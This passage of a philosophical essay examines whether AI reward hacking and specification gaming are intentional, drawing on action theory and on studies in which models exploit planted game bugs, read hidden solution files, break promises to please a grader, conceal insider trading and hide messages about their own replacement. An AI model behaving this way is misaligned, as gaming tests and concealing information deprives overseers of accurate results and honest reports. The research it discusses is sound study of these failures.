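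The popular claim that a gaming system succeeds at its own objective is therefore true on two of these readings, but only on one of them does the score measure the success. (On any of them, the boat's very first lap of the lagoon may have been an accident.)

The display on the screen matters because a boat that wanted points but had no way of knowing about the buoys would still chase the targets, and we would mistake it for a boat that wanted targets. On Davidson's account, agents act on a desire and a belief together, and the same behaviour fits many different pairs of desire and belief. To find out what a system wants, we have to know or control what it has registered about its situation.

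*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that agents are systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A mouse that turns left for cheese would turn right if the cheese were more likely to be on the right. A rock may happen to be the right size to slow the water in a pipe, but it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. A boat that circles even in empty water has something in common with the rock, which fits the reading on which the boat has no goal. The comparison is imperfect, since the rock's size is a coincidence, whereas training produced the boat's loop because it earned points. Such a boat might also still steer round an obstacle, so the line between having a goal and having a habit is not sharp.

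The same problem arises with language models. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes AI systems that care about something like reward from systems that have a rote tendency to hard-code the expected answers to faulty tests, though both could produce the same program.

### The coin at the end of the level

Nobody seems to have tried the buoys on the original boat, but researchers have run similar experiments on a different video game. In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a system trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, and nothing else earned any. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the system ran skilfully to the end of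 the level and generally ignored the coin.

Here the specification was correct, because the designers wanted the system to get the coin and rewarded it for doing so. It still learned to do something else that had always coincided with getting the coin in training. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation and contrast it with failures caused by a badly specified reward. Unlike a system that games its specification, the CoinRun system scores badly. Its behaviour departs from both the specification and the designers' intent, and fits only its own learned objective, if it has one.

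The system might have learned to head for the wall at the end of the level, which the coin had always been next to, rather than to go right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The character reached the wall 114 times and passed through it every time.

The training method also uses a second network, the critic, which guides the policy's training by estimating how much reward to expect. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, while the policy acted as if its goal was to go right, and the designers had rewarded reaching the coin. "The system's objective" could refer to any of these. The policy seems the right place to look when judging deviance, because only the policy chooses actions.

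The score was a poor guide to what the system was pursuing. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment and found that its system picked up the randomly placed coin in 59.13 per cent of levels. A baseline agent managed 55.50 per cent, and the paper suggests that the small advantage may come only from avoiding monsters and lava better. The system did not seek out the coin, and ran on past it. Yet in more than half of the levels it collected the full reward for something it apparently wasn't trying to do.

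Changing the training levels was enough to change what the system learned. Langosco and colleagues found that it did much better if 2 per cent of the levels had a randomly placed coin. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, scattered the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level, and the resulting system went for coins anywhere. The reward for a coin was the same throughout, yet it led to at least two learned objectives, which is good evidence for Turner's point that a reward doesn't settle which objective a system learns.

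Langosco and colleagues also tried to calculate whether a system has a goal at all. For an observed path τ they compared two probabilities:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)  and  p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d)

The expression on the left is the probability of the path if the system is pursuing some reward R, averaged over all the candidate rewards using weights η(R) set beforehand. The expression on the right does the same for "devices", which are fixed rules d with no goal. If the left-hand number is larger, the path looks goal-directed. In a small maze, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a system was goal-directed when it went to the place where the goal used to be. The probability was 0.0674 for a system that had memorised one route and got stuck when its starting point moved. The method shows that the claim that a system has no goal can be tested, but it needs a list of candidate goals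 with sensible weights, and Langosco and colleagues say that it quickly becomes impractical for large systems.

### Would another action have done as well?

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test for which effects of an action the agent intended. Under this test, an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent had that outcome been guaranteed under it. For example, Alice intends her plants to grow when she waters them, because she wouldn't bother if they were certain to grow anyway.

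They state the test in a structural causal influence model, a diagram of causes and effects in which some points stand for decisions, some for chance events and some for utility, meaning how good things are for the agent. In one of their examples, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. In the diagram, arrows run from the fire to the insurance payment and from the payment to Bob's utility. An arrow also runs from the fire to Alice's car, but none runs from her car to Bob's utility.

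Suppose the insurance pays 100 and the garage is worth 60 to Bob. Burning it would then leave him 40 better off than leaving it alone.

- **The payment.** Guarantee Bob the insurance money whether or not there is a fire. Leaving the garage alone is now worth 100, which is at least as good as 40. He intended to get the money.
- **Alice's car.** Guarantee that her car is destroyed whether or not there is a fire. Leaving the garage alone is still worth 0, which is worse than 40. He did not intend to destroy her car, although he knew he would.

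The full definition also requires the smallest set of outcomes that passes the test, so that the car can't slip in alongside the money.

This test gives a clear answer for the boat if we know what its utility is. If its utility is points, guaranteeing it the 100 points even if it races would make racing just as good as looping, so it intended the points. It also intended the target hits, as a means to the points. It did not intend the fires and collisions, because guaranteeing those would not make racing any better. If its utility is the target hits themselves, guaranteeing the points would not make racing any better either.

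Since nobody can read a utility off a neural network, Ward and colleagues add a version of their definition of intent that needs only behaviour. A system intended an outcome if it changes what it does once that outcome is guaranteed. They prove that the two versions agree for a system that always finds the best policy for any altered environment and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so. In CoinRun, the ordinary system still carries on to the end of the level when the coin is placed directly in front of it, so by this test it didn't intend to get the coin. The system trained on varied coin positions no longer heads for the end, which shows that it did intend to get the coin.

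They also tried it on GPT-4, after instructing the model to make a user say "banana". GPT-4 dropped hints about a long yellow fruit. It stopped when the user mentioned a banana unprompted, but kept hinting when the user mentioned an apple instead.

In another trial by Ward and colleagues, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him to make the explosive, since it changed its behaviour once that outcome was guaranteed. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may instead have alerted GPT-4 to what the instructions were for, or changed how it weighed being helpful against being harmless. In either case, the sentence did more than guarantee the outcome. Every experiment that tries to discover a language model's goal by rewording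 its prompt runs the same risk.

Ward and colleagues want a definition that people can use without first refuting those who deny that AI systems have intentions. They say they are defining the intention *with which* an agent acts, as distinct from intentional action, although their formal definitions use the phrase "intentionally causes". The distinction matters in the case of the gunman whose shot stampeded the pigs. If his victim had been certain to die anyway, he would have had no reason to shoot, so he shot with the intention of killing, whether the bullet or the pigs caused the death. We can use this test to identify what an agent was after, but not to decide whether the agent got it in the right way, which is the question that deviant causal chains raise.

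### Testing what language models are after

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (May 2026), Kei Nishimura-Gasparian, Robert McCarthy and David Lindner built eight settings in which a language model can score well by doing something nobody wanted. In two, one easy and one hard, the model must write code that passes a set of tests, one of which expects a wrong answer. In another, it must summarise several articles, but one file is empty and the scoring script checks little more than the length of each summary. Two are multiple-choice questions in which a wrong or misaligned answer earns the most reward. The other three give the model an office job, in sales, email or customer service.

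The customer service setting comes closest to testing what objective a model pursues. The model answers queries for a software company, with instructions to end each conversation with a link where the customer can rate its performance. The researchers take the rate at which the model omits the link for belligerent customers and subtract the rate for friendly ones, setting negative results to zero. A model that omitted the link for 30 per cent of belligerent customers and 10 per cent of friendly ones would score 20 points.

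Because the score is the difference between the two groups' omission rates, a model that is merely forgetful will omit the link equally often for both and score about zero. The instructions don't tell the model to get good ratings, so if it hides the link from angry people in particular, it may be pursuing good ratings for some reason of its own. The email setting uses a similar comparison. A colleague emails the user to recommend a new AI assistant, and the researchers check whether the model hides the message more often when the new assistant would replace the model itself than when it would replace an assistant for Slack.

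But a link may be missing for other reasons. The model may have learned from human writing that one doesn't ask a furious customer for feedback, or an angry conversation may hit the ten-message limit before the model has said goodbye. Following Ward and colleagues' test, an experimenter could tell the model that this customer has already left a five-star rating that can't be changed, and see whether the link comes back. If it does, the model was probably avoiding a bad rating; otherwise, tact is a better explanation.

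We can't learn much about a model's own aims from the sales setting, because the prompt gives it one. The model plays a sales representative on the last day of the quarter, and the prompt makes reaching the quota its "top priority". Only one sale is valid, and it isn't enough to reach the quota. A model that records an invalid sale, such as one that belongs to a colleague, has pursued the aim it was given at the expense of other things it should have respected.

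The researchers compared four pairs of openly available models, each a model before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. In every pair the later model gamed more often, with relative increases of between 32 and 170 per cent. A rise of 170 per cent would take a model from gaming 10 per cent of the time to 27 per cent. The smallest increase came from a pair whose earlier model had already learned from the written reasoning of other reasoning models. Across all four pairs, the rate rose by an average of 301 per cent in the coding settings and 43 per cent in the others.

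The figures are consistent with reinforcement learning giving models the objective of getting high scores, but they also fit other explanations. Much of this training used coding problems, so the models may have learned particular coding habits. Some earlier models struggled with the more complicated settings and weren't capable of gaming them, so part of the rise in gaming may reflect greater skill. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the gaming comes from exploits that training rewarded and how much from the general style of reasoning that training instils.

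*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026) came closer to the test with the buoys, because the researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed what a model believed about its reward. They trained two copies of the same model, each on thousands of invented documents such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader (the automated process that scores a model's answers) rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and was given a coding task that it could complete only by breaking the promise.

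They ran this on versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. An early version broke its promise 40 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24 per cent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a version from late in the run, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, which widened the gap from 16 points to 78.

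The experiment had to set the grader against the leadership because, without that conflict, a model that follows the grader may only be guessing at what people want. In earlier trials that planted one belief at a time, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favoured a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must want to comply, and adopted the style.

The researchers also planted beliefs about trivial matters, such as whether the grader prefers single or double quotation marks in code. These trials are in one way more telling, because the choice of quotation marks doesn't affect how well the code works, whereas breaking the promise finishes the task as well as pleasing the grader. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models' tendency to side with the grader rose on average during training, while their behavior in conflicts that didn't involve the grader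 changed little.

To check their method, Højmark and colleagues trained models to please a known party and tested whether the method could identify that party. It usually could, but a model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader in three of four evaluations. They attribute this to weak training of that model. They may be right, but the result casts some doubt on a method whose main finding is that models favour the grader. The increase in favouring the grader over the course of training is harder to attribute to a flaw in the method, since they applied the same method to every version of o3.

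This is evidence against the view that the late o3 model only repeats old habits. Its behaviour changed when its beliefs about the grader changed, just as the points-seeking boat would change course for the buoys. It doesn't refute Turner's claim that systems won't care about reward chiefly for its own sake, because Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking even if it pleases the grader only as a means to something else. The finding also doesn't extend to every system that games its tests. They note that a model could learn a narrow trick, such as marking hard tests to be skipped, without any general interest in the grader. When they tested two models that others had trained to cheat, the average shift towards the grader on one coding feature rose from 33 to 86 points in one model, but only from 2 to 15 in the other.

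### Whether the objective is the system's own

Even if such a test reveals an objective, it leaves open whether the objective belongs to the system, as the independent researcher Yakov Shkolnikov argued in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (September 2026). The paper is about experiments on deception, but its argument also applies to gaming. If someone is given a misleading script and told to read it aloud when a certain situation arises, the listener is deceived, but the strategy came from the script. A language model may likewise get its objective from the prompt or from its training, and an experimenter who gives a goal to a character in a prompt has not thereby discovered a goal in the model.

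Shkolnikov tested this with a fictional trading system called Alpha, which has traded on inside information and must report to its manager. One prompt gave the model only this role. A second added a motive for concealment by stating that Alpha's objective was to preserve the gains and that an honest report would forfeit them. A third also supplied a tactic, crediting public analysis and not mentioning the source. Compared with the motive alone, adding the tactic raised the preference for concealment by about 48 percentage points in Google's Gemma 4 26B and 24 points in Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B.

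In a further trial, the prompt told Alpha to maximise quarterly returns. This raised Gemma's preference for concealment by 12 points when concealment protected the gains and by 3 points when it lost them. For Qwen, the increases were 9 and 4 points. A system pursuing returns should have become more honest when concealment lost the gains. Shkolnikov treats the comparison as exploratory because checks on whether the models had taken in the payoffs fell short. Still, it is a warning against inferring a model's objective from its prompt, since mentioning a goal can change a model's behaviour without making that behaviour track the goal.

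Shkolnikov concludes that no existing experiment shows that a deceptive objective is the model's own. A model's training and input, together with some randomness in word choice, fully determine what it writes, so explaining its behaviour never requires a further objective that originated inside the model.

If a system's objectives weren't its own because they came from elsewhere, people might not have any of their own either. A student who copies a classmate's homework may have got his ambition from his parents, but he still copies intentionally. The causal theory of action requires that a reason cause the action in the right way, regardless of where the reason came from. Anscombe's shopper can make a mistake relative to his shopping list even if his wife wrote it. To ask whether an exploit was deviant for a system, we need an objective that actually guides the system's behaviour, but that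 objective can come from elsewhere.

Shkolnikov's question about origins matters more for predicting what a model will do under a different prompt. We don't need to answer it to check whether the sales model was trying to meet its quota. We could let the valid sales meet the quota and see whether the model still records the invalid ones.

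## Accidental exploits: what deviance in the agent would look like

If systems that game their specifications usually achieve their goals in the way they intended, there should be other cases in which a system achieves its goal by a fluke. To recognise one, we would have to know what the system intended without inferring it from what happened next. This is easier when a person has the intention and a machine carries it out, as with a brain–computer interface.

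Yashin imagines a user who moves a picture into a folder by looking at it while sensors record her brain's electrical activity. The interface classifies one pattern of activity as "select" and another as "delete", and it occasionally makes mistakes. This time it would have missed her command, but she happens to blink, which distorts the recording so that the interface classifies it as "select". The picture goes where she wanted, and it would not have done so without her intention. Yashin still denies that she controlled the selection, because the interface doesn't work by blinking. This is basic deviance, as with the climber whose nerves loosen his grip.

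In a second version she doesn't blink, but one computing error inside the interface cancels out another. Yashin calls this deviant too. He then imagines a near-perfect interface to which the designer has attached a module that sometimes swaps the two commands. When the swap works, the user deletes the picture she meant to move. When the module tries to swap the commands and fails, the picture moves, and Yashin counts this as an ordinary action because the interface itself worked properly. The user can't tell apart the cases where the picture moves, since the movement is all she sees.

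### Luck, flukes and failed attempts

We can construct similar cases for AI systems. Two cases in the table use bugs that Roth, Samanta and colleagues planted in ordinary games to test whether language models would exploit them (*Hack-Verifiable Environments*, 2026). In Wordle, the player has to guess a secret five-letter word, but the altered game accepts shorter guesses and fills in the missing letters from the secret word. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another and must never put a larger disk on a smaller one, but the altered game allows this.

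| Case | What the system was aiming at | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| An untrained program makes a random move that happens to earn a reward | Nothing | Luck without an intention |
| A coding agent sets out to delete a file. Its command comes out garbled and causes a crash, and the crash destroys the file | Deleting the file | Deviant chain |
| The same crash destroys a different file | Deleting the file | Failed attempt |
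| The secret word in Wordle is FLAME. A model means to guess FLAKE but sends only FLA, and the game adds the M and the E | Winning | Deviant chain |
| A weak model loses track of the disks in Tower of Hanoi, puts a large one on a small one, and finishes early without noticing | Solving the puzzle | Depends on what it counted as solving |

The coding agent's deviance is basic or nonbasic depending on where the command was garbled. A language model writes a command a few characters at a time, choosing them partly at random, and other software passes the command to the computer. If the model had settled on one command and the random choice turned it into another, the model never issued the command it meant to, and the deviance is basic. If the model wrote what it meant to write and the other software garbled it, the deviance is nonbasic, as with the gunman and the pigs.

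But someone could reply that the random choice is part of the agent, and that the model had not settled on any command before it wrote one. Yashin's user has an intention that exists outside the machine. The closest equivalent in a language model is a plan it wrote earlier, so the best evidence of a deviant chain would be a written plan to run one command, followed by a different command that happened to achieve the same result. The agent's own account might not help, because it would look in the folder, find the file gone and report success.

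If the model in the Tower of Hanoi case only wanted to get the disks onto the last peg, it would have made the same move had it known about the bug. By Lumer's test, then, the slip doesn't spoil its success, just as the goalkeeper's touch doesn't spoil the footballer's goal. If the model wanted to solve the puzzle by the rules, it failed without knowing it. In both cases it didn't exploit the bug on purpose, but software that checks only for illegal moves will record an exploit.

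*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, tested models on programming and research tasks. One task allows models to use only a few operations from a programming library. Models often scored very well by using forbidden operations that the scoring program failed to catch. METR left this task out of its count of reward hacking because it couldn't tell whether the models had broken the rule as a strategy or had forgotten it.

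Another METR task involved programming contest problems in Rust. In many runs the model wrongly assumed that it had been given the answers and wrote code to read them. METR counted this as reward hacking because it looked like something that reward hacking in training might have instilled, but admitted that trying to read answers that don't exist may not be cheating.

In the Rust case, the model had an aim and did not achieve it, the reverse of the lucky random move. It isn't specification gaming by Krakovna and colleagues' definition, because the attempt didn't satisfy the specification. But it is better evidence of the model's aim than an accidental success would be. It is weaker evidence that the model intended to cheat, because a model that believed it had been given the answers may also have believed it was allowed to use them.

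Anyone who searches only for suspiciously high scores will miss failed attempts to cheat and pick up accidental exploits. METR started with high scores on one set of tasks, then read every run in the three groups of tasks where it had found cheating. This turned up far more attempts, many of which had failed. On another set of tasks, METR had a second model read the transcripts and estimate how likely any cheating was to be intentional.

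### One exploit through training

The soldiers that ran out of bounds in the StarCraft experiment had another exploit, which Mikayel Samvelyan described to Dharna and colleagues. The learning programs earned points for damaging enemies' health or shields, and some enemies' shields recharge. The soldiers repeatedly damaged these enemies and let their shields recharge instead of killing them.

Nobody seems to have recorded the first time this happened, but we can work out how such a pattern could form. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains a common training method called Q-learning, in which a program keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in situation s. After each action it adjusts the estimate in the direction of the error:

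R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward the agent has just received, Q(s′, a′) is its estimate of the value of the best action in the new situation, and γ discounts later rewards.

Suppose a soldier faces an enemy whose shields are down. It can finish the enemy off, which it estimates is worth 4 points, or back off, which it estimates is worth 0. Backing off earns nothing immediately, but it lets the shields grow back, and the soldier already expects 8 points from shooting at an enemy with full shields. We set γ to 1, hold those 8 points fixed, and let each adjustment correct a quarter of the error. The soldier picks the action with the higher estimate, except for an occasional random move.

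The first time the soldier backs off, the move is random. The error is 0 + 8 − 0 = 8, so the estimate for backing off rises to 2. A second random retreat raises it to 3.5, and a third to about 4.6. This is more than the 4 points for finishing the enemy off, so the soldier makes the fourth retreat because of the rewards from the first three, not at random.

The American philosopher Fred Dretske thought that this kind of history could turn a mere cause into something like a belief. *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (Lockery and Stich, 1989) explains his idea with a rat in a cage with a light and a lever. Some state of the rat's brain occurs whenever the light is on, but at first this state doesn't make the rat press the lever. Then the rat happens to press it while the light is on, and gets food. Because pressing brings food only when the light is on, repeated rewards gradually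 connect the brain state to the pressing. In Dretske's terms, learning recruits the state as a cause of the movement because of what the state indicates. From then on, the state represents the light and works as a simple belief that guides the rat's behavior.

Dretske also separates two causes of the trained rat's behaviour. The light is the triggering cause, which makes the rat press the lever now. The past rewards are the structuring cause, which explains why the light makes the rat press the lever rather than do something else. The soldier's first retreat had no earlier payoffs behind it. By the fourth, the sight of an enemy without shields triggers the retreat, and the earlier payoffs explain why it does.

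In this example, the exploit stops being accidental at the fourth retreat. With the many training methods that adjust probabilities instead, there may be no such moment. If an exploit occurs in 1 per cent of runs at the start and in 2 per cent a little later, about half of the later occurrences would have happened anyway, and there may be no fact about which half. Once the exploit occurs in 50 per cent of runs, training accounts for all but about one occurrence in fifty. *SimHack* (2026), which tries to predict when exploits will take over a training run, defines the onset of reward hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled runs contain a hack. An exploit that started out rare stops being accidental well before that step.

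Butlin accepts that reinforcement learners become agents gradually, as learning comes to explain more of what they do. But an event can be non-accidental without being intentional. A heart pumps blood because natural selection favoured hearts that did, and Butlin agrees that a heart isn't an agent. He thinks reinforcement learners are different because their training is sensitive to what an action makes possible later, as when the soldier learns to back off for the sake of a later shot. He calls this minimal agency, which doesn't require plans or reflection.

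The accidental first exploit is usually not a case of agent-level deviance. At the start, the soldier had no aim that backing off could have fulfilled by luck. If it later acquires one, backing off fulfils that aim by skill, in the usual way, so there is no deviant causal chain at either stage. The exception would be a system that already aimed to get points when it stumbled on a new way to get them.

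Dretske's account of desire is harder to apply to AI. According to Ludwig's *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (1993), Dretske identified a basic desire for something with the tendency to form these connections when that thing results. The rat wants food in the sense that food strengthens whatever led to it. In an AI system, this tendency belongs to the training procedure, which developers often switch off before they release the system. Taken literally, Dretske's account implies that the finished system keeps its beliefs but loses its desires. Butlin avoids this odd result by holding that a system that can no longer learn still acts, because its past learning explains what it does.

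Ludwig starts from the intuition that we aren't asking about someone's learning history when we ask for his reasons. If we were convinced that a man had existed for only five minutes, we would still explain his behaviour by what he wanted and believed. But Ludwig rests his case on two other objections. The first is that the same belief can lead to different behaviour. A man who believes he has been insulted may do nothing, return the insult or throw a punch, depending on what else he believes and wants. Dretske ties a belief to the kind of movement that learning recruited it to cause, which leaves the rest of this behaviour unexplained. The second objection, which Ludwig considers deeper, is that the rat's brain state comes to represent the light only once it already causes the pressing, so the fact that it represents the light can't explain why it causes the pressing. Lockery and Stich think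 Dretske's account is useful for animals but a poor model of human thought.

The five-minute man matters here because a language model can exploit a bug that it never encountered in training. If it reads the game's code, notices the bug and works out how to use it, even its first exploit is not an accident, and we don't need a history of rewards for that trick to explain it.

A language model may also learn its first exploit by imitating another model. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes training data written by a more advanced model, in which 1.2 per cent of the examples contained hacks that nobody had asked for. A model that learns to imitate such examples can start reinforcement learning already knowing the exploit. Its first use of the exploit is then neither a random move nor something it has been rewarded for before. Butlin would say that it isn't yet an action either. In his view, a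 system that has only learned to copy an agent isn't itself an agent, because its own learning took no account of the results of the copied actions.

### Planted exploits

Roth and colleagues wanted to count exploits without having a person or another model judge each case. They gave each model a text-based game and access to a mock set of files, and planted four kinds of exploit. In single-player games, one file held the solution, and some games also had a bug in code the model could read. In two-player games, one file held the opponent's private instructions, and the model could use another file to write messages that the opponent would see at every turn. Software flagged a run when the model used one of these exploits.

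Twelve models played 21 games, with five runs per game. In each run, the model played the game three times and remembered the earlier plays. A run counted as exploitative if the model used a planted exploit in any of the three. The average rate was 17.2 per cent, the mean of the rates for the four kinds of exploit. Individual models ranged from 8.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to 28.5 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. Models used bugs in 34.8 per cent of runs, read the opponent's instructions in 17.5 per cent, opened the solution file in 12.7 per cent and tried to manipulate the opponent in 3.8 per cent.

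Roth and colleagues ask whether these exploits were deliberate, and compare the models to a child who puts a large disk on a small one even after hearing the rules. They argue that accidents become less likely as models become more capable. As more specific evidence, they cite the models' written reasoning and the way models repeat an exploit once they have found it. But they concede that they can't always tell, because a model may open files out of curiosity and a weaker one may trigger a bug by accident.

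That concession matters most for the bugs, which produced the highest rate. In the altered version of Minesweeper, revealing the same square twice shows the player where the mines are, and a forgetful model could easily do that by mistake. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini and Google's Gemma 4 31B never used any of the other three kinds of exploit, yet they set off bugs in 40 and 36 per cent of runs. Models that make illegal moves by mistake would produce this pattern, but so would models that consider exploiting a bug acceptable but leave the files alone. Some of the 17.2 per cent may therefore be accidents.

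The written reasoning is much stronger evidence when it describes the exploit in advance. In one Tower of Hanoi game, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the code, noted that a bug would let it place larger disks on smaller ones, and said it would use the bug to finish in far fewer moves. If it then did so, it acted as it intended, and the exploit wasn't deviant for the model. Other passages are less clear. In a Wordle game, the same model wrote that it understood the rules and would also check the files for hints. The instructions had pointed out the files and had not said they were off limits, so this could be curiosity. The published passages prove that some exploits were planned, but not how many, because Roth and colleagues selected them.

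In one passage, Claude Sonnet 4.6 seems to go from breaking a rule by accident to breaking it on purpose. It was solving a sliding-tile puzzle, where a tile may move only into the empty space. It remarked that its first move had swapped two numbered tiles and that the game had accepted the move, then decided to use swaps to solve the puzzle quickly. The first swap may have been a slip or a test, but the later ones were planned. No training took place in between, and the model only had to notice that the first swap had worked.

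For most models and games, exploits became more common as the game became harder. In Tower of Hanoi, this could partly be because of slips, since a perfect solution takes 7 moves with three disks and 127 with seven, leaving many more chances for an illegal move. But Roth and colleagues made Wordle harder by cutting the guesses from six to two, which leaves fewer chances to send a short word by mistake. An increase in Wordle exploits is therefore better evidence of intention. In the hardest version of another Wordle experiment, they encrypted the solution file and put the key in a separate folder. Models exploited the file less often when it was harder to reach, but a model that finds the key and decrypts the file does not do so by accident.

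### Intention or habit

Evidence from repetition comes from Roth and colleagues, who had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row, 20 times each. The models could remember earlier games, and a file containing the solution was hidden among other files. Two other models never opened the file in this set-up. The first exploit often came only after several games, but once a model had exploited the file, it almost always did so again. Roth and colleagues call this pattern "addictive" and consider it hard to attribute to chance.

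They are right about chance, but a rat that presses a lever for food also repeats itself. The models' networks did not change between games, so reinforcement can't have created a habit during the experiment, though a model could have brought one from training. Its memory also contained an example of itself opening the file, and language models tend to continue patterns in the preceding text. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) recounts a case from Dennis Stampe that shows how this could happen without any desire. A tennis player who doesn't want to double-fault believes that serving in a certain way will make him do so, and the belief itself makes him serve that way.

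The higher rate of exploits after the first one could also be partly a statistical effect. Suppose that in half of the runs the model exploits the file in 90 per cent of games, and that in the other half it never does. The overall rate is 45 per cent, but the rate after a first exploit is 90 per cent, even though the first exploit changed nothing, because only runs of the first kind are counted. This can't be the whole explanation, because the first exploit would then nearly always come in the first game or two, and the models often took longer. Finding the file evidently did change what they did afterwards, but they may only have learned where it was.

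An experimenter could separate habit from intention by leaving the previous game's word in the file. A model trying to find the secret word should notice that the clues contradict the file and stop relying on it, whereas a model acting from habit would keep submitting the old word. Roth and colleagues didn't try this, but they published a passage in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled that a decrypted file had helped it in the previous game and set out to check whether the same approach would work in the new one. This passage is better evidence of intention than the high rate of repetition, because a model that treats its trick as something that might fail has more than a habit.

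## Intentional under which description

Suppose a model had an objective and achieved it in the way it planned, and an experimenter has ruled out luck and habit. Whether the model's exploit was intentional still depends on how we describe what it did.

Davidson illustrates this with a man who comes home and flips a switch. He turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler that he is home. Davidson says that the man did one thing, of which these are four descriptions. His wish to turn on the light explains why he flipped the switch but not why he alerted the prowler, which he had no reason to do. So the same act was intentional when described as flipping the switch and unintentional when described as alerting the prowler. Similarly, Hamlet intentionally kills the man behind the curtain, who is Polonius, but he doesn't intentionally kill Polonius. Davidson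 concludes that an act is intentional only "under a description", and that there is no class of intentional actions, because Hamlet's act would have to be both in it and outside it.

In Davidson's theory, a reason for an action under a given description includes a belief about the action under that description. *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* (Di Nucci, 2013) explains how strict this requirement is. If a man wants to illuminate the room and believes that turning on the light will do so, we have a reason for his turning on the light but not for his flipping the switch, because that belief isn't about flipping the switch. The desire can be almost anything, including a wish to waste energy or stretch an arm. To apply this to an AI system, we need to know what it took its action to be as well as what it wanted.

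Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), reached a similar view by asking "Why?". Her example is a man pumping water, which somebody has poisoned, into the tank that supplies a house. He is moving his arm, operating the pump, filling the tank and poisoning the people who live there. He is also casting an odd shadow on some rocks. If we ask why he is casting the shadow and he answers that he didn't know he was, he isn't casting it intentionally. If we ask why he is moving his arm, he says he is operating the pump, and if we ask why he is doing that, he says he is filling the tank. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he does one of these things *because* he is doing the next, and the shadow is not part of that order. Paul (2011), in *Deviant Formal Causation*, states the resulting rule that an act is intentional under all and only those descriptions that the agent could offer in answer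 to "Why?" without having to observe himself.

This rule may be too strict. Davidson mentions a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies and can't tell whether he is succeeding. If he is, he is making ten copies intentionally, although he doesn't know it. A model that tries a trick without being sure it will work is in the same position. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, adds that people who deceive themselves act intentionally but have false beliefs about why. A language model's answer to "Why did you do that?" is therefore inconclusive evidence about its reasons.

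### One exploit under six descriptions

The sorting function described earlier returns stored answers for the programmer's ten test inputs and can't sort any other list. Suppose the model that wrote it had the objective of making the tests pass, and everything went as it planned.

| What the model did | What it must represent or aim at for this to be intentional | Does our assumption guarantee this? |
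|---|---|---|
| Output this code | It means to write these lines | Yes |
| Made the tests pass | It wants a pass and believes this code will get one | Yes |
| Exploited a flaw | It believes the tests let through code they are supposed to catch, and it relies on that | No |
| Didn't do the task | It believes the task is to sort any list, and that its code won't | No |
| Cheated | It believes a rule or shared understanding forbids this, and breaks it to gain a pass | No |
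| Defied the programmer | It knows what she wants and means to go against it | No |

The guarantee covers only the first two rows because outputting the code and making the tests pass are stages in a causal chain that starts from the model's objective. In a non-deviant route, those stages follow each other in the right way. The other descriptions relate the same code to something outside the chain: what the tests are for, what the programmer asked for, which rules apply and what she wants. God and the Good Life's *Anscombe's Intention* gives the example of a man who knows that he is sawing a plank but not that it is Smith's plank. We can't tell from how well he saws whether he knows whose plank it is.

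"Exploited a flaw" is the easiest of these descriptions to take for granted. To write its function, the model had to rely on there being only ten inputs. But it may have taken the ten input-output pairs to be the whole job, as they would be if someone had asked for a table of the number of days in each month. In that case, it relied on a flaw without regarding it as a flaw. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came much closer to exploiting a flaw intentionally when it announced that it would use the bug in Tower of Hanoi.

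The man at the switch alerted the prowler unintentionally, but Davidson says that a person can only cheat or lie intentionally. So if the model didn't mean to cheat, it didn't cheat. He also says that nobody can misinterpret an order intentionally, because misinterpreting it means failing to do what one was trying to do. If the model thought that the ten tests were the whole job, it misinterpreted the request and did not cheat. Critics of Palisade's chess study suggested that the models might have seen a puzzle with a chessboard in it. They were likewise denying that the models had cheated, rather than excusing them for it.

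In everyday speech people are less careful, and may call it cheating when a newcomer breaks a rule he never learned. Speaks discusses a professor who tells a student that her comment is the stupidest he has ever heard, without realising that this is rude. Speaks suggests that when many of us want to call him intentionally rude, we may only be holding him responsible for something he should have known. People who say that a model cheated may similarly mean that such a capable model should have known what the programmer wanted.

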